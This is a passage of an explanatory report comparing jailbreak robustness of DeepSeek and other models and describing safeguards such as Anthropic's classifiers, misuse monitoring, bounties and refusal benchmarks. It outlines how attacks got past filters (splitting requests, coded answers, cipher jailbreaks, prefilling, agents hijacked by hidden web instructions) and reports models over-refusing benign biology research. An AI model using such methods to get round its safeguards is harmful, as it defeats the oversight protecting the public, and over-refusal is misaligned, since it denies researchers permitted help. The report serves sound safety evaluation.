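- In DeepSeek's own tests, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), jailbreaks got unsafe answers from R1 85.9% of the time and from V3 36.4% of the time.
- Zhou and colleagues found R1 safer than V3 on general requests and against jailbreaks, but less safe on cyberattacks and the misuse of code tools.

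Reasoning training may therefore have made R1 less safe in some respects, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reasoning can also help a model refuse. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which R1's reasoning identified a disguised request as harmful and its answer was then fairly safe. In other cases the reasoning identified the harm, but the answer still complied.

A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek did too little safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls R1's harmful answers unsurprising for this reason. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, similarly told WIRED that the model might have been cheaper to build, but that the investment had perhaps not gone into safety (quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*). This differs from the claim in Cisco's post, because a cheap method that damages safety would be a problem for everyone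 who copies it, whereas a developer can make up for missing safety training by doing more of it.

More training would still have limits. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, found that fine-tuning easily removed the guardrails of R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro had internal safeguards, but the three attacks in *Security Stress Test* succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. The testers used DeepSeek's official API, so any safeguards DeepSeek ran outside the model also failed to stop the attacks.

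### The political framing of the CAISI evaluation

In NIST's announcement, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so the choice of subject was political. That is a reason to check the figures carefully, but a difference of 94% to 8% is too large to come from small choices about scoring, and DeepSeek's own tests also found R1 very vulnerable to jailbreaks.

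The conclusion about foreign AI goes well beyond the evidence. CAISI tested one Chinese developer, whose models were all open-weight, against a group of American models that were mostly closed. Nationality, developer, openness and the amount of safety training all differed, and the evaluation can't separate their effects. Llama 3.1's 96% in the Cisco test shows that an American model could be almost as easy to jailbreak as R1.

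Politicians and commentators nevertheless applied the result to Chinese models in general. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said that the evaluation confirmed Chinese models were easier to subvert, and compared them to "Huawei on steroids". Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking result is relevant to that bill because an official using a hijacked agent could lose data without doing anything wrong. The jailbreaking result is much less relevant because it would matter only if officials themselves asked for help with crimes.

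People also kept citing the figures after DeepSeek had released newer models. Tom's Hardware pointed out at the time that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released the same week. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) still wrote, in the present tense, that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. CAISI had measured this for R1-0528, which was by then more than a year old. The other two DeepSeek models in the evaluation were less secure than R1-0528, so the ratio was, if anything, too low for them, but it is not evidence about later models.

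CAISI's independence has since come into question. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were answering to the White House, and that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. This makes CAISI less likely to publish a follow-up that outsiders trust. The report came more than a year after the DeepSeek evaluation and isn't evidence that anyone altered the results.

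### What the critics got right

Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is the most detailed attack on the evaluation, which it calls a political "hit piece". Hartford makes the uncensored Dolphin models, which Souly and colleagues used because the models rarely refuse requests, and so has an interest in how people see uncensored models, but the arguments can be checked against the data.

Hartford's best point is that CAISI left out the open models most people would think of, such as Llama and Mistral. Hartford argues that including them would have shown that weak safeguards are common in open models, not specific to DeepSeek. The Cisco test supports this for Llama 3.1, and the test by Zhou and colleagues supports it for Llama 3.3, which was easier to jailbreak than R1.

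CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, which was in the American group. Elsewhere in the essay, Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figure. The prefilling results support this for attackers who control the start of the answer. But gpt-oss probably resisted the jailbreak that CAISI used far better than DeepSeek did, which is evidence against the idea that all open models are about equally weak.

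Hartford also attributes DeepSeek's weakness to lower spending on safety training. This explanation is plausible and close to what Cisco's Sampath said, but it doesn't make the gap any smaller. Neither does the complaint that CAISI did not test early American models such as GPT-3, since someone choosing a model in 2025 would want to compare it with the alternatives available then. The objection to CAISI's private benchmarks is stronger, because nobody outside CAISI can repeat those tests.

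Hartford spends much of the essay arguing that DeepSeek's weights contain no backdoors or spyware, and that a model running on the user's own machine sends no data anywhere. NIST didn't claim in its announcement to have found a backdoor. The argument about data holds for a model that only writes text, but not for an agent that can send email or use the internet. If such an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, it can send a user's passwords to an attacker, even when it runs on the user's own machine. Hartford does recommend adding a separate model to filter prompts and responses.

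### Chinese responses

DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Dyos asked about the Cisco test. The Chinese defence ministry's statement about "slander and smear" rejected an American official's claim that DeepSeek had helped the Chinese military, and did not concern the test (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*, China Daily). The ministry made the statement in June, three months before the CAISI evaluation.

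Chinese researchers have found similar weaknesses in Chinese models. According to the ChinAI newsletter article *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the state-backed research institute CAICT reported that harmful output from one 2025 Chinese reasoning model tripled under attack. CAICT did not name the model, so it may or may not have been R1. The article also describes work at Peking University on a different flaw in R1, in which a short, harmless question about mathematical trees could make the model reason without stopping.

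Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1. Ticong reports that Huawei says their version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, blocks nearly all common threats and is more resistant to jailbreaks. Blocking common threats is easier than resisting an algorithm that searches for new ones. If an independent test like Cisco's confirmed Huawei's claims, it would be good evidence that the original R1 mainly lacked safety training and that another developer could add it to public weights.

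## 2025: classifiers and monitoring around closed models

On February 3, 2025, three days after Cisco published its test of DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic announced new filters for Claude and invited the public to break them. Anthropic had run the same jailbreaks on the same model with and without the filters, so the results in its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), show how much protection the filters added.

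### How a guarded service handles a request

Suppose someone disguises a request for help with a chemical weapon and sends it to a service with a full set of safeguards. The service handles it in up to five stages:

1. An input classifier estimates how likely the request is to be harmful. If the estimate is too high, the service blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model.
2. The main model reads the request and may refuse it because of its refusal training.
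3. If the model answers, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop it midway.
4. Afterwards, an automated review flags suspicious conversations for staff, who can investigate the account and close it.
5. If a jailbreak got through, the developer retrains the classifiers to recognise it.

Only the second stage depends on protection stored in the model's weights.

The third stage is hard to build because chatbots display their answers as they write them. Checking only complete answers would keep every user waiting, but a host can't take back text that a user has already seen. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind Anthropic's filters, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the output classifier to estimate, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The service stops the answer once an estimate passes a threshold. This method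 also depends on the surrounding software working correctly. One tester seemed to have beaten the system completely, until the researchers found that an error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

Anthropic has used a technique called self-assessment for the fourth stage since June 2026. After each response, the service asks Claude to assess the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude returns the kind of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

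Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms if few users are malicious. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, self-assessment would flag about ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, so staff would need the priority scores to decide what to read first. The review also comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

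The fifth stage became unusually public in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. The US government responded with export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

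Anthropic considers the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Neither the suspension nor the repair would have been possible if the model's weights had been published.

### Training classifiers from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

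Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude to turn the rules into training data. The model wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also generated new attacks automatically and used ordinary requests from contractors to teach the classifiers what to allow. They fine-tuned other Claude models on this data to act as the classifiers. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate more data without waiting to collect real examples.

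The first prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found one. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

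The second version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Without the classifiers, 86% succeeded. With them, 4.4% did. In terms of the earlier formula for a service's failure rate, the filter missed about 5% of the attacks that worked on the model:

0.044 / 0.86 ≈ 0.05.

The model was the same in both conditions, so its refusal training can't account for the improvement. (On a sample of prompts from the bounty, refusal training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding the prototype's two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.)

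The second version refused 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant difference. It also needed 23.7% more computing power. The refusal rate was low partly because the second version covered a narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

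### The public challenge

The public challenge was useful because people can adapt to a defence in ways that synthetic attacks can't. Over a week, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

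The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker without expertise would have trouble telling a correct answer from a wrong one. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company can repair them in a live service.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the earlier bounty had counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that answered some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reason for the choice was that making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In the bounty, the best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, even after combining several jailbreaks. If a project had ten independent steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer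 on each, the chance of getting all ten would be

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%.

This argument works well for novices but less well for someone with training, who may need help with only one or two steps. Nine of the 113 reports in the bounty contained substantial answers to more than six questions under the looser standard of half the detail. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had reworded the questions to sound harmless or produced very long answers that happened to match the grading criteria. Still, the model may have given out harmful information even without a universal jailbreak.

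### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses in the first system. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the request. The output classifier checked answers without access to the request, so coded answers could appear harmless.

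The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, which they call an exchange classifier. This raised the cost of the filters by half. To bring the cost down, they added a cheap first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The average cost per exchange is then

c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Their first version of this design used a small classifier costing a third as much as the large one, and passed on about 10% of traffic, for an average of 0.43 c₂.

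The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the main model already calculates while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls about eightfold, to about 0.055 c₂. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to test each design. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

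| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk flaws / attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 28% | 5 / 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

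The savings are very large, but the evidence for better robustness is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, and there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. All three newer designs had lower rates than the first, so luck is a less likely explanation. But the models being guarded also differed, and the bounty's questions and payments changed over time.

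Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its rate was only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from better training and calibration of the classifiers, not from the new arrangement.

No bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the final version to answer all eight questions, which was the standard for a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small classifier, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

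### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards at several companies, so their progress can be compared. Its main measure is how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a rise in that time from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two unnamed systems, both tested on requests about biological misuse.

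Part of the increase from ten minutes to seven hours may come from fixing a single known weakness. The experts broke the first system in ten minutes by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but they had to invent a new one for the second. The increase is still valuable, because the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But seven hours is about one working day for a specialist, and the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

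Protection was also very uneven. In one model, the safeguards took about five hours to break for biology but about ten minutes for other subjects. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported that the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. The institute found that safeguards on open-weight models failed quickly, but so did those on some poorly defended closed services.

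The institute credits investment rather than smarter models partly because of data from a public competition, in which a standard measure of capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents on many kinds of misuse, so the figure doesn't directly explain the gains in biology. The institute attributes those gains to additional safety training, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, to monitoring, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster repair of jailbreaks. It doesn't separate their effects, so the timings can't be used to tell which mattered more.

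In 2026 the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Davies had reported a time of ten minutes for subjects outside biology. The tests differed, but the longer time for GPT-5.5 is consistent with strong protection having spread to cybersecurity by then.

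### Gaps in coverage and the cost of closing them

Classifiers protect only the subjects that their developers have chosen. Anthropic lists what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block, such as malware and sabotage of power or water systems, and what falls outside them, such as scams that involve no hacking. (Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects.)

Broader coverage is harder in subjects where harmful and legitimate requests look alike. Security professionals routinely break into their clients' systems to test them, and a classifier can't easily tell whether the client has agreed. Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly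 stricter than those of any other frontier model, citing the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic has since rewritten the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier to allow more harmless research.

New attacks are a bigger problem for the subjects that classifiers do cover. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic researchers later ran it against the company's own biology classifier. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful requests past the classifier, depending on which of three Claude models was answering.

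This result is much worse than the bounties had suggested, and it shows why it is dangerous to treat human testers' failure to break a filter as an upper limit on what attackers can do. Zhu and colleagues consider the method a threat from well-resourced attackers. The attack also has to be optimised by trial and error against the live filter, which should create a chance to detect it through account monitoring, although their test did not measure that.

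### Jailbroken models keep most of their ability

Even a successful jailbreak may produce poor answers. Souly and colleagues found this in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues later saw it too. Two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. If every jailbreak that got past the filters weakened the model this way, filters would do some good even when they failed, because attackers would get worse answers.

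Zhu and colleagues tested whether this still holds for newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, to five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, much as a persistent attacker would. They measured the loss as

loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

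Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks use ciphers, which more capable models are better at decoding. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under the institute's automated attack, which was the best at evading the classifier and among the least damaging to the model.

The losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Jailbroken models may therefore be less dependable for long projects than for single questions. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable, and the trend across models supports this advice.

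### Guard models that anyone can download

Classifiers are also available outside closed services, because several developers publish the weights of guard models, which are language models trained as classifiers. These include Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Mistral has added Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language and that, according to Mistral, performs as well as models seven times its size.

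A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model wants to stop its customers from misusing it, and can put one of these guards around it. The company could also build a probe like Anthropic's, because it has access to the model's activations. Such a probe takes little compute. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

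Publishing a guard gives attackers a copy to practise on. They can search for a jailbreak on their own computers, with as many attempts as they like and without risking an account ban, and then try it on a company that uses the same guard. A company that trains a private classifier, or at least adapts a public one, should be harder to attack this way.

The developer can't control how people use the guard either. Cisco acknowledges that OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard only for classifying content, but tested it as a chatbot because anyone who downloads the weights can use it as one. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded 79% of the time on the larger version, compared with 61% on the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size. These rates don't measure how well the guard filters content.

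Someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it can run it without a guard. The guard is a separate program, so leaving it out requires no jailbreak, fine-tuning or editing of the weights. A probe is just as easy to leave out, because it reads the model's activations but isn't needed to generate answers.

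## 2025 and 2026: tests that separate a model from the safeguards around it

Anthropic's tests with and without classifiers covered a closed model and a narrow set of requests about weapons. DeepSeek made a similar comparison for its open-weight models R1 and V3, using a much broader set of harmful requests. Two projects from 2026, RefusalBench and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, give some outside evidence on whether a refusal comes from a model or the service around it.

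### DeepSeek's filter

A safety report in a later version of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes the "risk control system" that DeepSeek runs around R1 in its own services. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords about safety and ethics. If any match, the system sends the exchange to V3 with a prompt to check the answer against 11 rules. The rules cover crime, violence, discrimination and privacy, as well as milder faults such as promising to ship a parcel. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

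This design is simpler than Anthropic's. The keyword check reads only the user's message, so a harmful request that avoids the keywords never reaches V3, whatever the answer contains. The review also happens after the model has answered, so some users may be able to copy a harmful answer before it disappears.

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese about each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, which gave 1,120 questions. For the jailbreak test, it combined them at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o sorted the responses into unsafe answers, safe answers and rejections. A safe answer engages with the question and warns about the risks, while a rejection just declines.

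| System | Unsafe, ordinary questions | Rejected, ordinary questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
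| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

R1 was by far the least safe system under jailbreaks without its filter, but the same model with the filter was safer than all four of the other developers' models.

In terms of the earlier formula, the model gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak prompts, and the share that the filter missed was

0.043 / 0.859 ≈ 0.05.

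These figures are almost identical to Anthropic's for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The close match is a coincidence, because the tests used different subjects and prompts. Still, the results show that a filter can do as much for an open-weight model as for a closed one, provided that whoever hosts the model runs the filter. DeepSeek recommends that other companies offering R1 run one, and it published its review prompt in full.

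#### Why jailbreaks made the service safer

The filter did much worse on ordinary questions, where it missed about a third of R1's unsafe answers (8.5 / 25.2 ≈ 0.34). Jailbreak templates therefore cut the filtered service's rate of unsafe answers from 8.5% to 4.3%, while more than tripling the rate for the model alone.

The keywords may explain this. A jailbreak template adds a lot of text to a question, which gives the software more chances to find a match, and the review prompt given to V3 also includes a warning about jailbreaks. The results by subject fit this explanation. The filter missed 23% of R1's unsafe answers about illegal activity, which probably involves more recognisable words, compared with 46% of those about discrimination.

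If so, an attacker would do better to avoid these templates and ask inconspicuously. DeepSeek tested a fixed collection of jailbreaks and did not adapt them to the filter, so 4.3% is probably much too low for a determined attacker. Three attacks nearly always worked on the later V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API, which also suggests that the company's filtering is weaker than this test implies.

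The filter also withdrew some acceptable answers. On ordinary questions, the share of safe answers from R1 fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, a loss of about one in 14 safe answers. All the questions were on sensitive topics, so the loss in everyday use should be smaller.

DeepSeek had a commercial reason to make its filtered service look good but no obvious reason to exaggerate how unsafe R1 was without the filter. The 85.9% for the unfiltered model is therefore easier to trust than the 4.3% for the filtered service.

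#### HarmBench and fifty languages

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, but found the benchmark's judge unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o, a larger model. Without the filter, R1 had a safety score of 35%, compared with 67% for V3, 73% for GPT-4o and 83% to 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and o1. The filter raised R1 to 89% and V3 to 96%. R1's low score partly reflects a fairly mild kind of harm, since DeepSeek reports that it did especially badly on copyright and would, for example, write out song lyrics on request.

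When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning from the judge, the model's unfiltered score rose from 35% to 58%. Much of the unsafe material was evidently in the reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues had also found.

In another test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages. The filter raised R1's score from 74.2% to 85.9%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. But the scoring favoured filters, because a safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. A service that rejected every question would have scored 80%, more than either R1 without its filter or GPT-4o (75.2%).

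### What the other models' rejections reveal

DeepSeek could switch off only its own filter, so its results for other developers' models reflect each model together with any filter around it. DeepSeek presumes that strict filtering caused o1's many rejections, but it could not check this.

The table still sets limits on how those models would behave without filters. Suppose a filter works only by replacing answers with rejections. The model underneath must then give at least as many unsafe answers as the service does. It can't give more than the service's unsafe answers and rejections put together, which is what would happen if the filter caused every rejection and every blocked answer was unsafe. So

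unsafe rate of service ≤ unsafe rate of model ≤ unsafe rate of service + rejection rate of service.

DeepSeek's own models can be used to check this reasoning. From the filtered results alone, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks could be anywhere from 4.3% to 91.6%, and V3's from 2.3% to 48.8%. The true rates, 85.9% and 36.4%, are in the upper part of these ranges.

| Model | Lowest possible unsafe rate without a filter, under jailbreaks | Highest possible |
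|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 87.7% |
| o1 | 12.1% | 91.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at least 38 percentage points safer than R1 against these jailbreaks. A filter can't account for that difference, so it most likely comes from training. But V3's 36.4% falls within Claude's range, so Claude may have been no safer than V3, an open-weight model that DeepSeek had released a few weeks before R1.

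The ranges for GPT-4o and o1 are too wide to be of much use. The model inside o1's service could have been the safest in the test or worse than R1.

DeepSeek concludes that open models face more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones because people who run them locally have no filter. This fits R1 well, but it doesn't fit Qwen2.5, which gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o, although Qwen2.5 may also have had a filter in this test. Without filters, DeepSeek's R1 and V3 differed by nearly 50 points, more than V3 differed from any of the closed services. R1 and V3 started from the same base model, so the difference must come from their later training.

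### RefusalBench

DeepSeek knew when its filter was on, but outsiders testing a closed service have to look for signs of a filter. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found such signs in Claude's refusals of biology questions.

The test has 47 groups of three prompts about designing and analysing proteins. Within each group, only the protein changes. It comes from an ordinary human source in the "benign" version, a more dangerous organism in the "borderline" version, and a toxin or tightly controlled pathogen in the "dual-use" version. All three could be part of legitimate research. A separate set of 15 prompts asks for clearly harmful help, which any well-trained model should refuse.

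The researchers put every prompt to 19 models five times. A refusal in the table means that the model declined or deflected the request.

| Model | Weights | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
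| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Across the three research categories, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, after adjusting for task type and risk level. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6 to 78 after accounting for the small number of models.

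#### Evidence of a filter around Claude

Anthropic's models refused 2,223 times in the main test, and 2,218 of those refusals (99.8%) had the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models gave a few standard refusals rather than reasoning about each case. They therefore attribute the high refusal rate to Anthropic's "access path", meaning the model together with any filtering, and not to the weights alone.

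The code is weaker evidence than 99.8% makes it sound. Three AI judges normally chose the code, and they could give "safety policy" to a refusal that the model had written itself. When a service returned a notice that it had filtered the content, however, the software skipped the judges and assigned this code automatically. The notices themselves are much better evidence. All of Claude's refusals of the clearly harmful prompts came back as filtered content, as did the overwhelming majority in a follow-up test. (The paper attributes the notices to Amazon's cloud in one place and to Anthropic's API in another. Either way, they came from the service and not from the model.)

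Two other results also suggest a filter:

- **Different models refused the same prompts.** Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 disagreed in only 6 of 703 matched trials, and Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same refusal rates in every category. Answers from separately trained models would normally vary more than this, particularly because the researchers used a setting that makes responses partly random. A shared filter in front of all three would explain the agreement.
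- **Instructions to the model made little difference.** In the follow-up, the researchers tried four system prompts on 36 of the questions, including one stating that the user was a qualified researcher doing approved work. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused every borderline and dual-use question. Their refusals of benign questions did vary, by up to 20 points, so the instructions had some effect.

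The evidence for a filter is therefore strong, but outsiders can learn little from it about Claude's own training. If a filter blocks a question before the model reads it, they can't tell whether the model would have refused.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign. Anthropic could have changed the model, the filter or both. The project's live results page, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, shows the newer Opus 4.8 refusing 57% of benign prompts, between the rates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Two of the three judges had changed by then, but this should matter little if most of Opus 4.8's refusals were also filter notices.

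#### Refusing research is different from resisting attack

RefusalBench contains no jailbreaks, and a high refusal rate may simply mean that a service is hard to use for biology. Kimi K2.6 refused almost as many benign prompts as dual-use ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro refused direct requests, but this did not protect it against prefilling.

To measure discrimination, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J:

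J = share of risky prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. When the dual-use prompts counted as the risky ones, Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79. Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, Opus 4.7 scored 0.23 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.04. It is debatable whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts at all, since they describe plausible research.

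The live page uses the clearly harmful prompts instead, which avoids that problem. On this measure, NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 0.93, second only to Grok 4.20 at 0.97. Nemotron refuses almost no benign prompts and about 93% of the clearly harmful ones. An open-weight model can therefore judge direct requests well, though the score doesn't show how well Nemotron resists jailbreaks or whether the company hosting it for the test ran any filter.

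### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models on December 1, 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out subjects such as bias and ideology, where people disagree about the right answer.

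Each model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of similar harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Unlike on HarmBench, a model can't do well by refusing everything.

The company's most important choice is to test closed models through their developers' own services and to run open-weight models locally without any safety classifiers. This is fair for its aim, which is to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model.

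The arrangement is unsuitable for comparing how well developers train their models, because it allows filters only on the closed ones. A company that added a good filter to an open-weight model would also get no credit in the index, even though the filter would protect its customers.

#### Separating API refusals from model refusals

Artificial Analysis therefore also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. This is more informative than a single refusal rate, but we still can't tell from it how a closed model would behave without the safeguards around it.

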